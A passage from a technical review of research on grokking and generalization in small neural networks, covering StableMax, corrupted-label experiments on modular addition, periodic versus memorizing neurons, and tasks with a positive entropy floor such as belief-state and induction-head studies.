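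$$s(x)=x+1\ \text{ for } x\ge0,\qquad s(x)=\frac{1}{1-x}\ \text{ for } x<0.$$

With this function, called StableMax, networks grokked on three standard tasks without any regularization, including addition with 40% of the table used for training. Their weight norm rose substantially as they grokked, so grokking does not require a falling norm.

With StableMax, the network has to keep increasing its scores, and usually its weights, to lower the loss, which makes the rising norm less surprising. If the correct answer scores 100 and each of the 112 wrong answers scores −100, the StableMax loss is still about 0.011 nats, whereas the exact softmax loss would be around 10⁻⁸⁵. These runs refute the claim that networks generalize only when the norm falls, but they don't show that the norm is irrelevant under ordinary softmax.

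These results are also compatible with much of the efficiency account. Efficiency concerns the size of the scores *at a given norm*, and a network can become more efficient while its norm grows. Varma and colleagues had already named grokking without weight decay as the biggest limitation of their explanation. They accepted that it makes the explanation incomplete, but not that it makes it wrong, and suggested that the implicit bias of gradient descent adds to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why grokking becomes slower with less weight decay but doesn't disappear. The reply is reasonable but speculative, and the implicit bias would have to act much faster than it did in the experiment without weight decay by Lyu, Jin and colleagues.

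Prieto and colleagues also offer an explanation for the delay. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower its loss by scaling up all its scores by the same factor, which leaves every answer unchanged. They found that after this point the gradient lies largely in this scaling direction. To test whether the scaling causes the delay, they built an optimizer that discards that part of the gradient. Networks trained with it generalized quickly, without the usual period of overfitting. In another experiment, they made memorizing harder by representing each number with 14 random binary digits instead of a separate symbol, and training and test accuracy rose together. Neither experiment used regularization.

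This explanation depends on labels that the network can fit perfectly. When the same input can have different labels, the scores that minimize the loss are finite, so softmax collapse need not occur. The long delay before generalization, and the need for weight decay to end it, may therefore result largely from clean labels and small training sets. The trigonometric computation could be more general, since it also appears in networks that generalize without a delay.

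## Experiments with permanently corrupted training labels

With clean labels, a memorized answer and a computed answer are the same. If a researcher permanently mislabels some training pairs, the memorized and computed answers differ on those pairs, and the network's outputs show which one it relies on.

In an experiment reported in an appendix to their grokking paper, Power and colleagues replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with answers from other training equations before training. They expected the network either to learn the rule without fitting the false equations, or to memorize them and become too complicated to generalize.

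Every run reached 100% training accuracy at some point, about as quickly as runs without false equations. Up to 1,000 false equations had little effect on generalization, but with more than that, the networks had to be trained on a larger share of the table to generalize. A network can evidently learn a rule along with many exceptions to it.

### The trade between fit and norm

A network trained on corrupted labels can memorize every training pair, compute the sum and memorize only the corrupted examples, or compute the sum for every input and get the corrupted examples wrong. Only the last option leaves the training loss well above zero.

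Storing an exception takes extra weight norm, because the stored answer has to outscore the answer that the rule gives. Weight decay penalizes that norm. If the penalty is strong enough, leaving the exceptions unfitted gives a lower total of loss and penalty. The loss then stays above zero, but only because of the penalty, and with weaker weight decay the same network could fit every label.

Experiments with static noise therefore test the tradeoff between fitting the labels and keeping the weight norm small. They don't test the effect of irreducible entropy, which arises when the noise is resampled, because then no network can fit the labels, however large its weights.

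### How a small network responds to wrong labels

Doshi and colleagues mapped which option a network takes. Their standard network had one hidden layer of 500 units that square their input, like the network in the margin theorem of Morwani and colleagues. They trained it on addition modulo 97 with squared error, using 2,000 full-batch steps of AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. They varied the training set from 10% to 90% of the addition table and the share of replaced labels from zero to 90%.

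They then sorted the results by final accuracy. Training accuracy here means agreement with the labels as given, wrong ones included.

| Outcome | Test accuracy | Training accuracy with 35% of labels replaced | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | At least 90% | At least 90% | Follows the rule and memorizes most wrong labels |
| Partial inversion | At least 90% | 70% to 90% | Follows the rule and memorizes some wrong labels |
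| Full inversion | At least 90% | Below 70% | Follows the rule even on wrongly labelled pairs |
| Memorization | Below 90% | At least 90% | Stores the training pairs without learning the rule |
| Forgetting or confusion | Below 90% | Below 90% | Does neither well |

"Inversion" means that test accuracy is higher than training accuracy. A network that always follows the rule agrees with about 65% of the labels in this example. Doshi and colleagues set the boundary for full inversion five percentage points above the share of unreplaced labels to allow for chance agreement and random variation.

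Doshi and colleagues trained a network four times on half of the table, with 35% of the labels replaced and a different weight decay each time. Without weight decay, the network ended with close to 100% accuracy on both training and test data. With a weight decay of 5, test accuracy stayed high, but the network memorized only some of the wrong labels and gave the true sum for the rest. With 15, it memorized none of them, and training accuracy levelled off near 65%. With 20, it first reached the same state, but then its weights shrank towards zero and both accuracies fell to chance. They saw this collapse only in networks that had already learned the rule, and only with adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

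These penalties are very strong. AdamW multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, here 0.01, so a weight decay of 15 shrinks every weight by 15% at each step. The standard setting of Power and colleagues shrinks weights by 0.1% per step, which is probably partly why none of their networks ignored the false equations from the start.

With regularization, training went through two stages. The network first grokked, reaching high accuracy on both the training labels and the test pairs. It then unlearned the wrong labels, and training accuracy dropped suddenly from about 100% to about 65%. The second stage resembles the cleanup that Nanda and colleagues found. Cleanup doesn't show up in training accuracy when all the labels are correct, because the network gives the same answers after it loses the memorized ones. Here, accuracy fell because the network no longer reproduced the wrong labels.

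Like weight decay, dropout and batch normalization (a layer that rescales each unit's output) favoured the rule and led to full inversion in the standard network. Smaller batches increased inversion even without an explicit regularizer. In one-layer transformers and deeper ReLU networks, however, only weight decay produced full inversion.

### Periodic neurons and memorizing neurons

To find out how one network can hold both the rule and the exceptions, Doshi and colleagues measured how closely each neuron's weights resemble a single wave. They took the Fourier transform $\hat w$ of a weight vector, which gives the strength of every frequency in it, and computed the *inverse participation ratio* (IPR):

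$$\mathrm{IPR}=\frac{\sum_k|\hat w_k|^4}{\left(\sum_k|\hat w_k|^2\right)^2}.$$

If the vector is spread evenly over all 97 entries of the transform, the ratio is 1/97, or about 0.01. A pure cosine has two entries of equal size, one for its frequency and one for the mirror image, so its ratio is 0.5. A neuron's IPR is the average over its two input vectors and its output vector.

In the coexistence run, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high IPR and one with low IPR. With more weight decay, the low-IPR group shrank and the high-IPR group grew, until hardly any low-IPR neurons remained at full inversion. Batch normalization instead left the low-IPR neurons in place but multiplied their outputs by smaller factors.

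Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time from the coexistence network, in two different orders:

- Starting with the *lowest* IPR, accuracy on the wrong labels fell, while accuracy on the test pairs and on the correctly labelled training pairs stayed high.
- Starting with the *highest* IPR, test accuracy fell, while the network continued to reproduce the wrong labels.

This is good evidence that the periodic neurons implement the rule and the others store the exceptions. A further hint is that when Doshi and colleagues removed the periodic neurons from the partially inverted network, its accuracy on the wrong labels rose, so the network must have stored some wrong labels that the rule had been overriding. Consistent with this, networks usually gave high scores to both the true sum and the given label on wrongly labelled pairs, and weight decay changed which was higher.

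### Learning the rule without weight decay

The coexistence run is relevant to the strong form of the claim about late training because an explicit penalty on the norm could not have selected the rule there. The result is more informative because the run used squared error, under which plain gradient descent stops once the network fits its targets exactly. Whatever favoured the rule therefore probably acted while some error remained.

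That doesn't refute the strong form. The network went on to fit nearly all its labels, so it may have spent much of the run at low loss. Under squared error, training accuracy can also reach 100% while the loss is still far from zero. And Adam rescales small gradients, so it can keep moving the weights when plain gradient descent would barely change them. The run in which Doshi and colleagues followed the IPR over time had clean labels and weight decay, so it doesn't show when the waves formed here.

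Some of their other networks are stronger evidence against it. With large training sets, some networks without regularization learned the rule but fitted only some of the wrong labels within the 2,000 steps. They ended with training accuracy below 90%, so their training loss was still well above zero. They probably had too few neurons, since this outcome disappeared when Doshi and colleagues increased the hidden layer to 5,000 units. If these networks also used waves, as their high test accuracy suggests, then neither weight decay nor a long period near zero loss is necessary for the mechanism.

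But learning the rule without weight decay is fragile under noise. Wang and colleagues' run without it failed with only 10% random labels. With a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, their network fitted nearly all the clean and random labels and generalized. With 5·10⁻⁴, it forgot the random labels but still generalized, and with 10⁻³ it failed to converge.

The loss function is probably the main reason for the difference. Wang and colleagues used cross-entropy, which Doshi and colleagues found needs much more regularization and gives inversion only in a narrow range of weight decay. Under squared error, a network that outputs 1 for the true sum and 0 for everything else has a total error of 2 on a wrongly labelled pair. Under cross-entropy, the loss on that pair keeps growing as the network becomes more confident in the rule, so the pressure to memorize the wrong label is stronger.

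The type of hidden unit may matter too. Doshi and colleagues found that ReLU networks needed more regularization than networks with squaring units, and Wang and colleagues used GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. So rule learning does not require weight decay in general, but weight decay can still determine the outcome in a particular setup.

### Fitting the wrong labels first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used a setup closer to the usual grokking experiments. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with cross-entropy, mostly with ReLU units and AdamW. The training set was half of the addition table, every replaced label was wrong, and the hidden layer had between 17 and 4,097 units. Each run lasted 200,000 epochs. Despite the noise, the larger networks grokked. They quickly fitted all their training labels, and their test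 accuracy rose much later.

The networks fitted the wrong labels slightly earlier than the correct ones. This happened with three different optimizers, and the gap was larger when wrong labels were rarer. Previous research had suggested the opposite, that networks fit typical examples before odd ones.

Liu and Lu explain this by noting that the wrongly labelled group is small, so the same update can reduce each member's loss more. Their explanation mostly restates the observation, because a small group also contributes less to the update.

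Wang, Liu, Lu and colleagues give a better explanation. In the clean table, each answer occurs only once for a given first number. A random label often gives a training pair the same answer as another training pair with the same first number. The network can then improve on both pairs by raising that answer's score for that first number, regardless of the second.

Random labels create shortcuts that the clean table lacks. With modulus 97, a training set of 80% of the table and 10% random labels, roughly three-quarters of the randomly labelled pairs share their label with another training pair that has the same first number, compared with about 8% of the correctly labelled pairs.

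Liu and Lu report the same effect on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but their numbers don't really support it. With 5% wrong labels, the network agreed with 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after the first epoch. A network that had memorized nothing would match the wrong labels about as often. It would give a wrong answer on 97.1% of the images, and if a corrupted label is always wrong, about one in nine of those answers would match the corrupted label, which is 10.8% of the images.

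### Network size and the price of memorizing

Liu and Lu also studied how generalization depends on network size. The *interpolation threshold* is the size at which a network becomes able to fit all its training labels. Test accuracy got worse near this threshold and improved again in larger networks, a pattern known as double descent.

Stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger sizes. This would be expected if memorizing increases the weight norm, since a wider network can limit the increase by spreading the stored answers over more neurons. The penalty for fitting the corrupted labels therefore depends on both the strength of weight decay and the network's width.

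Networks below the threshold behaved somewhat as if the labels were truly uncertain. They often gave the true sum on wrongly labelled pairs, but with less confidence, and they had higher test loss than larger networks. With 30% wrong labels, a network that follows the rule but allows for the noise should give the true sum a probability of 0.7, so its loss on clean test pairs is 0.36 nats however long it trains.

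In one variant, no choice of weights could fit all the labels. Liu and Lu forced the network to treat both inputs identically, so it had to give the same answer to 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. Random corruption usually gives the two orderings different labels. With half the table used for training and 30% of labels wrong, about a quarter of the training examples would conflict with their mirror image, so the empirical floor would be roughly 0.18 nats.

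Test accuracy then changed irregularly with network size. Stronger weight decay restored good generalization, and so did corrupting both members of each mirror-image pair in the same way, which removes the conflict. Liu and Lu did not examine which computation these networks used, so the experiment shows that the rule can survive some conflict but does not show whether the mechanism is the same.

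### A rule hidden under 80% noise

The ReLU networks generalized poorly when 80% of the training labels were wrong (about 5,110 wrong labels and about 1,280 correct ones). Liu and Lu nevertheless recovered nearly perfect test accuracy from some of these networks without further training.

They did so with a frequency filter. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in its output weights and kept only that frequency in its input and output weights. The filtered network computed the sum. A second network, built from the removed frequencies, mostly reproduced the wrong labels and hardly generalized.

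The filter is designed using knowledge of the right answer, namely that the rule consists of waves. But it does not adjust the phases of the waves, so it can recover the rule only if training has already aligned them as addition requires. Liu and Lu checked this alignment directly and found that it held approximately, with larger deviations at higher noise.

Replacing the activation function gave further evidence. After training, Liu and Lu swapped the ReLU for its mirror image, which keeps negative values and flips their sign. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved, and accuracy on the wrong labels fell. The arithmetic behind this is simple:

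$$\max(x,0)=\tfrac12|x|+\tfrac12x,\qquad \max(-x,0)=\tfrac12|x|-\tfrac12x.$$

The two functions share the first term, so the rule must rely mainly on that term. In a two-layer network, the second term only adds two scores, each of which depends on one of the two numbers. Scores of this kind can exploit the shortcuts that random labels create but can't compute a modular sum.

Whether a hidden rule counts as a mechanism depends partly on how "mechanism" is defined. The unfiltered network mostly gave wrong answers on held-out pairs, so the waves did not produce its output. Slight phase alignment across thousands of neurons might be enough for the filter to work, even if no part of the network used that alignment. Still, the finding shows that gradient training can produce the waves despite heavy noise and continued memorization. However, these runs used weight decay and the larger networks fitted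 their labels, so they don't show that the waves would form at a high loss.

### Whether the two kinds of neurons can be separated

Doshi and colleagues concluded that a network assigns the rule and the exceptions to distinct groups of neurons, and that removing the memorizing group leaves perfect generalization. Liu and Lu disagree. They ranked neurons by IPR and also by *strength*, the largest contribution a neuron could make to a score, and kept the top-ranked neurons that gave the best accuracy on a separate validation set. Keeping only these neurons improved test accuracy, especially with little noise, but far less than the filter did. Applying the filter to the selected neurons improved accuracy further, but still much less than applying it to the whole network.

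They conclude that the rule is spread across the network and that individual neurons contribute to both functions. In wide networks, however, the neurons that worked best for the rule did not overlap with a set large enough to reproduce the wrong labels, which partly supports Doshi and colleagues. Still, a group of neurons can be sufficient for a task without containing everything the network has learned about it.

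Doshi and colleagues' coexistence network had nearly perfect test accuracy before they removed anything, so they tested whether they could remove the exceptions without damaging the rule. Liu and Lu often started with networks that generalized badly, and tested whether removing neurons could make them follow the rule. The second test is harder, particularly when 80% of the labels are wrong.

Doshi and colleagues' loss curves also show some mixing. Without weight decay, removing low-IPR neurons from the coexistence network did not simply lower the test loss, because those neurons also cancelled unwanted terms that the periodic neurons produced. This effect doesn't show up in accuracy, which depends only on which output has the highest score.

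Separation is probably a matter of degree. Sorting the neurons works well with squaring units, squared error and moderate noise. But with ReLU units, cross-entropy and heavy noise, one neuron can carry both a wave and part of a stored exception, and only a method that works inside the neuron can separate them. The filter also did less well on a transformer. Keeping the 20 strongest frequencies of its output layer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and lowered accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8%.

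### Memorizing on top of the rule

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found a closer connection between the two. They trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks, corrupted 2% to 10% of the training answers, and did most of their analysis at 5%. One task was ordinary addition of four-digit numbers. The other was answering questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require combining two facts from the training data.

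On the addition task, the networks learned the rule before they learned the wrong answers. By step 4,000, they gave the correct first digit on nearly all the wrongly labelled training problems, although they had been trained only on wrong answers to them. After about step 5,000, they began to switch to the wrong answers, and by the end they had memorized them almost perfectly while still solving new problems.

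This order differs from the one in grokking and from the early lead of wrong labels in Liu and Lu's networks. The size of the task probably explains much of the difference. Du and colleagues trained on 40,000 of 16 million possible problems, and these problems share digits, so each example is evidence about the others. They also trained in batches of 2,048, and Liu and Lu expect small batches to weaken the early lead of wrong labels, because an update that helps to memorize one batch does little for the next.

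This result is stronger evidence against the strong form than the modular-addition runs are. At 5% noise, the first answer digit has a population floor of about 0.30 nats, and a network that has not begun to memorize cannot get much below it. The network therefore learned to add while its training loss was still well above the empirical floor of zero. It remains uncertain whether the network used the same computation as it would have with clean labels, because Du and colleagues compared different stages of the same run.

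Du and colleagues then examined the network after it had memorized the false answers. They applied its output step to its intermediate layers, a technique called the *logit lens*. On wrongly labelled problems, the third of the four layers favoured the true digit about 50% of the time and the false one about 10% of the time. By the last layer, these figures were close to 0% and 100%. The network still computed much of the true answer, then replaced it with the false one at the end. A larger model with about half a billion weights, also trained from scratch, showed the same pattern.

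In the task with two facts, memorization also relied on the intermediate step. A network has to identify Adam's mentor to answer the question about Adam correctly, but not to reproduce a memorized false answer. When Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from an intermediate layer, the network became worse at giving both true and false answers, though the damage was smaller for the false ones.

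For addition, they traced part of the memorization to small changes in single neurons. For the problem 3536 + 4028, whose false answer was 6108, the most influential neuron normally responded to sums in certain ranges. Memorization left its responses mostly unchanged, but its activation on this problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18. When they replaced the activations of an important later layer with those from before memorization, the network stopped giving many of the false answers and solved new problems perfectly.

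These neurons belong to both the rule and the exceptions, which supports Liu and Lu's side of the dispute. They also help explain why a few per cent of wrong labels do so little damage. The network stores an exception as a small, local change to an existing computation, which hardly affects problems elsewhere.

### Flipped labels and a provable case

In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved that a network trained without weight decay can learn a rule while fitting wrong labels. Their data form four clusters, centred at $\mu_1$, $-\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $-\mu_2$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are perpendicular. The first two clusters belong to one class and the last two to the other. Since opposite clusters share a class, no linear classifier can separate the classes. They flip a small constant fraction of the labels before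 training.

The first layer of a two-layer ReLU network was trained with plain gradient descent on the logistic loss, while the second layer stayed fixed. After a single step, the network fitted every training label, including the flipped ones, but did no better than chance on new data. The input dimension was much larger than the square of the number of training examples, so the training points were almost perpendicular to each other and a nearly linear classifier could fit each label separately. In later steps, the neurons gradually aligned with the cluster centres, and test error fell almost to zero while the network still fitted every flipped label.

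This looks like grokking when measured by accuracy, but it happens while the training loss has barely changed. The theorem requires a step size so small that an example's score grows by less than $1/n^2$ per step, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The guarantee covers only the first $\sqrt n$ steps, so no score can exceed about $n^{-3/2}$ in that time. For 10,000 examples, this bound is one millionth, so the training loss is still almost exactly its initial value of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

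The network therefore learns the rule long before late training begins, even though its training accuracy is already 100%. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that delayed generalization must come from a bias near zero loss. However, the rule is much simpler than modular addition, and only one of the network's layers is trained.

The proof also depends on the limit on the number of steps. As long as all the scores are tiny, every example has nearly the same influence on the gradient, and the more numerous correct labels outweigh the flipped ones. Once the loss falls substantially, the examples with the lowest scores start to dominate the gradient. Xu and colleagues leave open whether the rule would persist through that stage.

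## Small tasks whose answers stay uncertain

A network can memorize permanently corrupted labels, so the lowest training loss it can reach on them is still zero. Researchers can raise that minimum by drawing the training data from a random process with known probabilities. They can then calculate the minimum loss from the entropy of the process and check how close a network comes to it.

### Equal loss, different features

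Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained networks on three artificial languages. The first came from a random grammar with a 200-word vocabulary, and the second from a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. The third was text sampled from OPT, a language model with 125 million weights, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. The networks had to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides. The entropy floors were 3.196 nats for the grammar, 3.758 for the hidden Markov model and 1.865 for the OPT text.

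They then looked for networks whose losses were almost equal and close to the floor, and compared how useful the networks' internal features were for a second task. They measured this with a *linear probe*, which means they froze each network and trained only a new linear layer on top of it. For the grammar, the second task was to name which of 50 grammatical symbols had produced a given stretch of the sentence, 32 words long in task A and 16 in task B.

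| Model of the grammar data | Loss in nats | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

Adversarial training added an objective that made the features worse for the second task while leaving the word predictions intact. The lookup table used the true probabilities of each word given the others as its features, with no trained network. It predicted perfectly but had the worst features, so reaching the lowest possible loss does not determine what a network computes to make its predictions.

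These comparisons show that better and worse solutions exist at the same loss. To test whether ordinary training also moves from worse solutions to better ones late in training, Liu, Xie and colleagues continued training after the loss had levelled off. Accuracy on the second task kept rising. In the runs where they also tracked flatness, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on the grammar data and 4.0 on the hidden Markov data. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones at the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 points depending on the data.

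This is the most direct evidence so far of late selection above a positive floor. But "equal loss" is a looser standard here than in modular addition. A loss of 3.204 is 0.008 nats above the floor, and that gap is more than 30,000 times the entire test loss of the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. Some of the late improvement might therefore come from ordinary fitting that is too slight to see on the loss curve. Liu, Xie and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the remaining gap and report that it levels off too, which makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it. They varied training length, network size and the training objective, but not weight decay.

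### Flatness at a positive floor

Their explanation is that gradient noise drives the network towards flatter solutions. On a third grammar task, ordinary training gave a total loss curvature of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while adversarial training gave a curvature of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Curvature also fell during continued training and was lower in larger networks.

The supporting theorem uses a convenient fact about cross-entropy. When a model's probabilities equal the true ones, the covariance of the gradient over random examples is exactly the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the one-number model with a 70/30 label, for instance, the curvature is 0.21, the same as the variance of the gradient. The noise is therefore strongest in the directions in which the loss curves most. For a small learning rate $\eta$ and $B$ examples per step, the weights $\theta$ then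 drift along the set of best solutions according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{ds}=-\frac{1}{4B}\,\nabla_\Gamma \operatorname{Tr}\nabla^2L(\theta),\qquad s=\eta^2\times\text{number of steps},$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}\nabla^2L$ is the total curvature and $\nabla_\Gamma$ is the part of the gradient that points along the set.

Gradient noise persists when labels are uncertain, so the drift it causes continues indefinitely. A positive floor on the loss therefore doesn't end implicit bias late in training, although a different bias may replace the earlier one.

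However, the theorem is a weak explanation of the experiments. Apart from Thrampoulidis's objection to its proof, the predicted drift is very slow. With the learning rate of 0.001 and 4,096 examples per step that Liu, Xie and colleagues report, 30,000 steps give $s=0.03$, and dividing by $4B$ leaves a factor of about 2·10⁻⁶. Nobody would notice a drift of that size unless the curvature changes extremely steeply with the weights. They also trained most of their networks with AdamW, which the theorem doesn't cover.

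They also prove, for a toy language of matching brackets, that the flattest solution learns the feature needed for a second task. But every sentence in that language has as many left brackets as right ones, so the other brackets determine the missing one. Because the labels are deterministic and the proof assumes zero loss, it can't show that flatness selects good features when the answer is uncertain.

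It is hard to judge how much of this carries over to current language models. The networks had between 2 and 730 million weights, and their sentences were at most 32 words long. They filled in blanks, whereas most current models predict the next word. Liu, Xie and colleagues considered the floor out of computational reach for real, large-scale text. The few percentage points gained by late training may well depend on size, although the basic finding that networks with the same predictions can have different features does not.

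### Belief states in transformers

A linear probe measures whether features are useful, but it shows little about the computation that produces them. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) started from the computation that ideal prediction requires and looked for it in the network.

One of their sources, called Mess3, is a hidden Markov model with three hidden states and the symbols A, B and C. At each step the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two. It then emits its own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075. An observer sees only the symbols, so the best available summary of the past is a probability for each hidden state. This is the *belief state*. If $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ while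 emitting symbol $x$, the belief $b$ changes after each symbol to

$$b_{\text{new}}=\frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{\text{sum of the entries of } b\,T^{(x)}} .$$

If the belief starts at equal probabilities, an A changes it to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A then changes it to (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), while a B instead of the second A changes it to (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). If each belief is drawn as a point in a triangle, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

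Even an observer who knew the hidden state would have a loss of 0.69 nats per symbol, and one who looked only at the latest symbol would have a loss of 0.86. The lowest achievable loss for long contexts lies between the two.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on windows of ten symbols, then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its last layer to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared in the result. It was absent at the start of training, emerged gradually, and became more accurate as the loss approached its optimum. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to the wrong sequences, the fit collapsed to a single point.

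Mess3 is a weaker test than the picture suggests, because the probabilities of the next symbol already determine the belief. The second source separates beliefs from next-symbol predictions. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Two of every three bits are unpredictable, so the lowest possible average loss is about 0.46 nats per bit for an observer who has worked out where the cycle starts. This source has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next bit, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) and matched differences in next-bit predictions much less well ($R^2=0.31$). For this source, the beliefs were spread across all the layers rather than contained in any single one.

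A good predictor has to keep this information, because two situations with the same next bit can have different continuations later, but it need not keep it in a *linear* form. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts this source perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. So training produced one perfect solution rather than another, using ordinary stochastic gradient descent without weight decay and a loss that could never approach zero.

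It is less clear when that preference took effect. Training lasted a million steps of 64 fresh sequences each, and the reported measurements don't separate the period before the loss levelled off from the period after it. Shai and colleagues didn't vary weight decay or training length. They also acknowledge that they found the beliefs but not the circuit that updates them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how the update works, and interprets attention as moving information within the triangle of beliefs to build up the full pattern. It also notes that the same geometry appears in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time.

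### Statistical induction heads

In Mess3 the probabilities behind the data never change, so a network can store them in its weights. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) instead drew a new Markov chain for every training sequence. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one, according to a table of transition probabilities. Because each sequence has a new random table, the network has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence it is reading.

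The best estimate comes from counting. With two symbols, if the current symbol has occurred eight times before and symbol 1 followed it six times, the probability of symbol 1 is

$$\frac{6+1}{8+2}=0.7 .$$

A two-layer, attention-only transformer learned to do this. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it. In the second, the current position attends to all the symbols that came right after earlier occurrences of the current symbol, and adds them up. An *induction head* is a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of a symbol and copies what came next. This one is called "statistical" because it outputs proportions.

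The floor and the stages of training are easy to compare for two symbols. The following values are calculated for long sequences:

- A uniform guess has a loss of 0.69 nats.
- Using only the overall frequency of each symbol gives about 0.56 nats.
- Knowing the transition probabilities gives about 0.48 nats. Having to estimate them adds roughly 0.01 nats at the end of a 100-symbol sequence.

The networks went through these strategies in order. They quickly learned to use the overall frequencies, relied on them for a long time, and then improved abruptly as the induction head formed. Test loss fell suddenly, as it does in grokking, but the networks had not memorized a training set. Edelman and colleagues think the simple strategy may have delayed the better one. When they changed the data so that overall frequencies were useless, the networks learned the full solution much faster.

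Their analysis of a simplified model suggests another reason for the wait. At the start, the gradient pushes the second layer towards the right solution, but it gives the first layer no useful information about looking one position back until the second layer has partly aligned. The transformer's two layers seem to depend on each other in a similar way.

The induction head formed because it lowered the loss, which was still about 0.08 nats above the floor, so late training, as defined here, had not begun. This is good evidence that a precise, interpretable mechanism can arise without a period near zero loss, and even without a choice between equally good solutions. It is weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, since Edelman and colleagues used AdamW without reporting how different strengths of weight decay compared. They did train one-layer networks for eight times as long, but these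 never learned more than the overall frequencies.

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the experiment assumes unlimited data. With a small, fixed collection of chains, a network could also memorize their transition tables and identify which chain generated its input. Memorizing would then compete with counting, much as it competes with the trigonometric rule in modular addition.

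### Modular arithmetic above a positive loss

None of these sources has a version with deterministic labels to serve as a control. Modular addition does, but few experiments raise its loss floor.

The only direct test of resampled label noise found so far is an unpublished student report, Tchoutzine (2026), in *T-Grokk*. The networks were trained on half of the table for a task with modulus 97, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. When half the labels are replaced at each step, the loss floor is about 2.95 nats if the replacements are drawn uniformly from all 97 answers. The networks still reached 100% test accuracy at every noise level up to 50%, taking 300 steps without noise and 600 steps with 50% noise. With 50% static noise, test accuracy ended at 95.6%.

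If the result holds up, a network can learn the rule while its loss never falls below almost 3 nats. That would count against the strong form of the claim about late training, at least for answers on held-out pairs. But the report does not examine the computation, and all its runs used the same strong weight decay. Even the clean run generalized only 50 steps after it fitted its training data, so there was little grokking for the noise to speed up. The report's claim that resampled noise is 33 times faster than static noise also needs care, because it appears to divide the full length of the run, 20,000 steps, by 600.

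The result is at least plausible in theory. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyzes a simpler setting and finds that resampled noise keeps memorization within a fixed range while the network continues to learn the real signal. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports a related experiment on *sparse parity*, where the label depends on whether an even or odd number of a few hidden input bits are on. Networks trained with random label noise still did better than chance and sometimes reached 100% accuracy, but with a constant learning rate they did not always settle on a perfect solution.

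Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, raised the floor in another way. They first trained a "teacher" transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. Then they trained "student" networks on some of the same pairs, using the teacher's probabilities for all 113 answers as labels. They could flatten these *soft labels* by raising the temperature, the number that divides the teacher's scores before softmax. The student's floor is the entropy of the soft labels.

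At a temperature of 0.1, the labels were almost deterministic, and students with enough data generalized after a delay, even when their teacher had only memorized its training pairs. At a temperature of 10, students of a memorizing teacher copied it closely and, like the teacher, failed on new pairs, even though they trained five times as long. Students of a teacher that had learned the rule generalized almost at once, and from less data.

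Flatter labels have higher entropy, but they also specify the relative scores of all the wrong answers. Each training pair then determines 112 score differences instead of only requiring the right answer to be well ahead, so less of the solution depends on the optimizer. The experiment supports the theory of finite solutions described earlier, but it isn't strong evidence that the floor matters, because it can't separate the effect of entropy from the effect of the teacher's extra information.

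A positive loss doesn't require uncertain labels, either. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained networks on ordinary, noise-free modular addition with updates whose length does not shrink when the gradient does. In 20 runs with modulus 31, they watched a stretch of training from step 4,500 to step 12,000. Training accuracy stayed at 100% and the training loss varied by less than 8%, yet held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. Meanwhile the share of hidden activity that depended only on the sum $a+b$ grew from about 0.02 to 0.12. (Even a maximum-margin network reaches only 0.4 on this measure.)

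They also proved that this can happen with a loss within about 0.02 nats of that of a uniform guess, though only from specially constructed starting weights. So the changes that researchers associate with late training require the network to fit the training set, but not to reach a loss near zero. The entropy floor in these runs was still zero, so nothing in the data prevented the networks from becoming more confident.

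### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have varied only the entropy floor while keeping the task, architecture and number of steps the same. The network and task of Nanda and colleagues would suit such a study, because the mechanism is known and they have already measured how it develops. With modulus 113 and replacements drawn evenly from all answers, the floors would be as follows.

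| Labels replaced at each step | Entropy floor in nats | Best lead of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | No limit |
| 1% | 0.10 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 35% | 2.28 | 5.4 |

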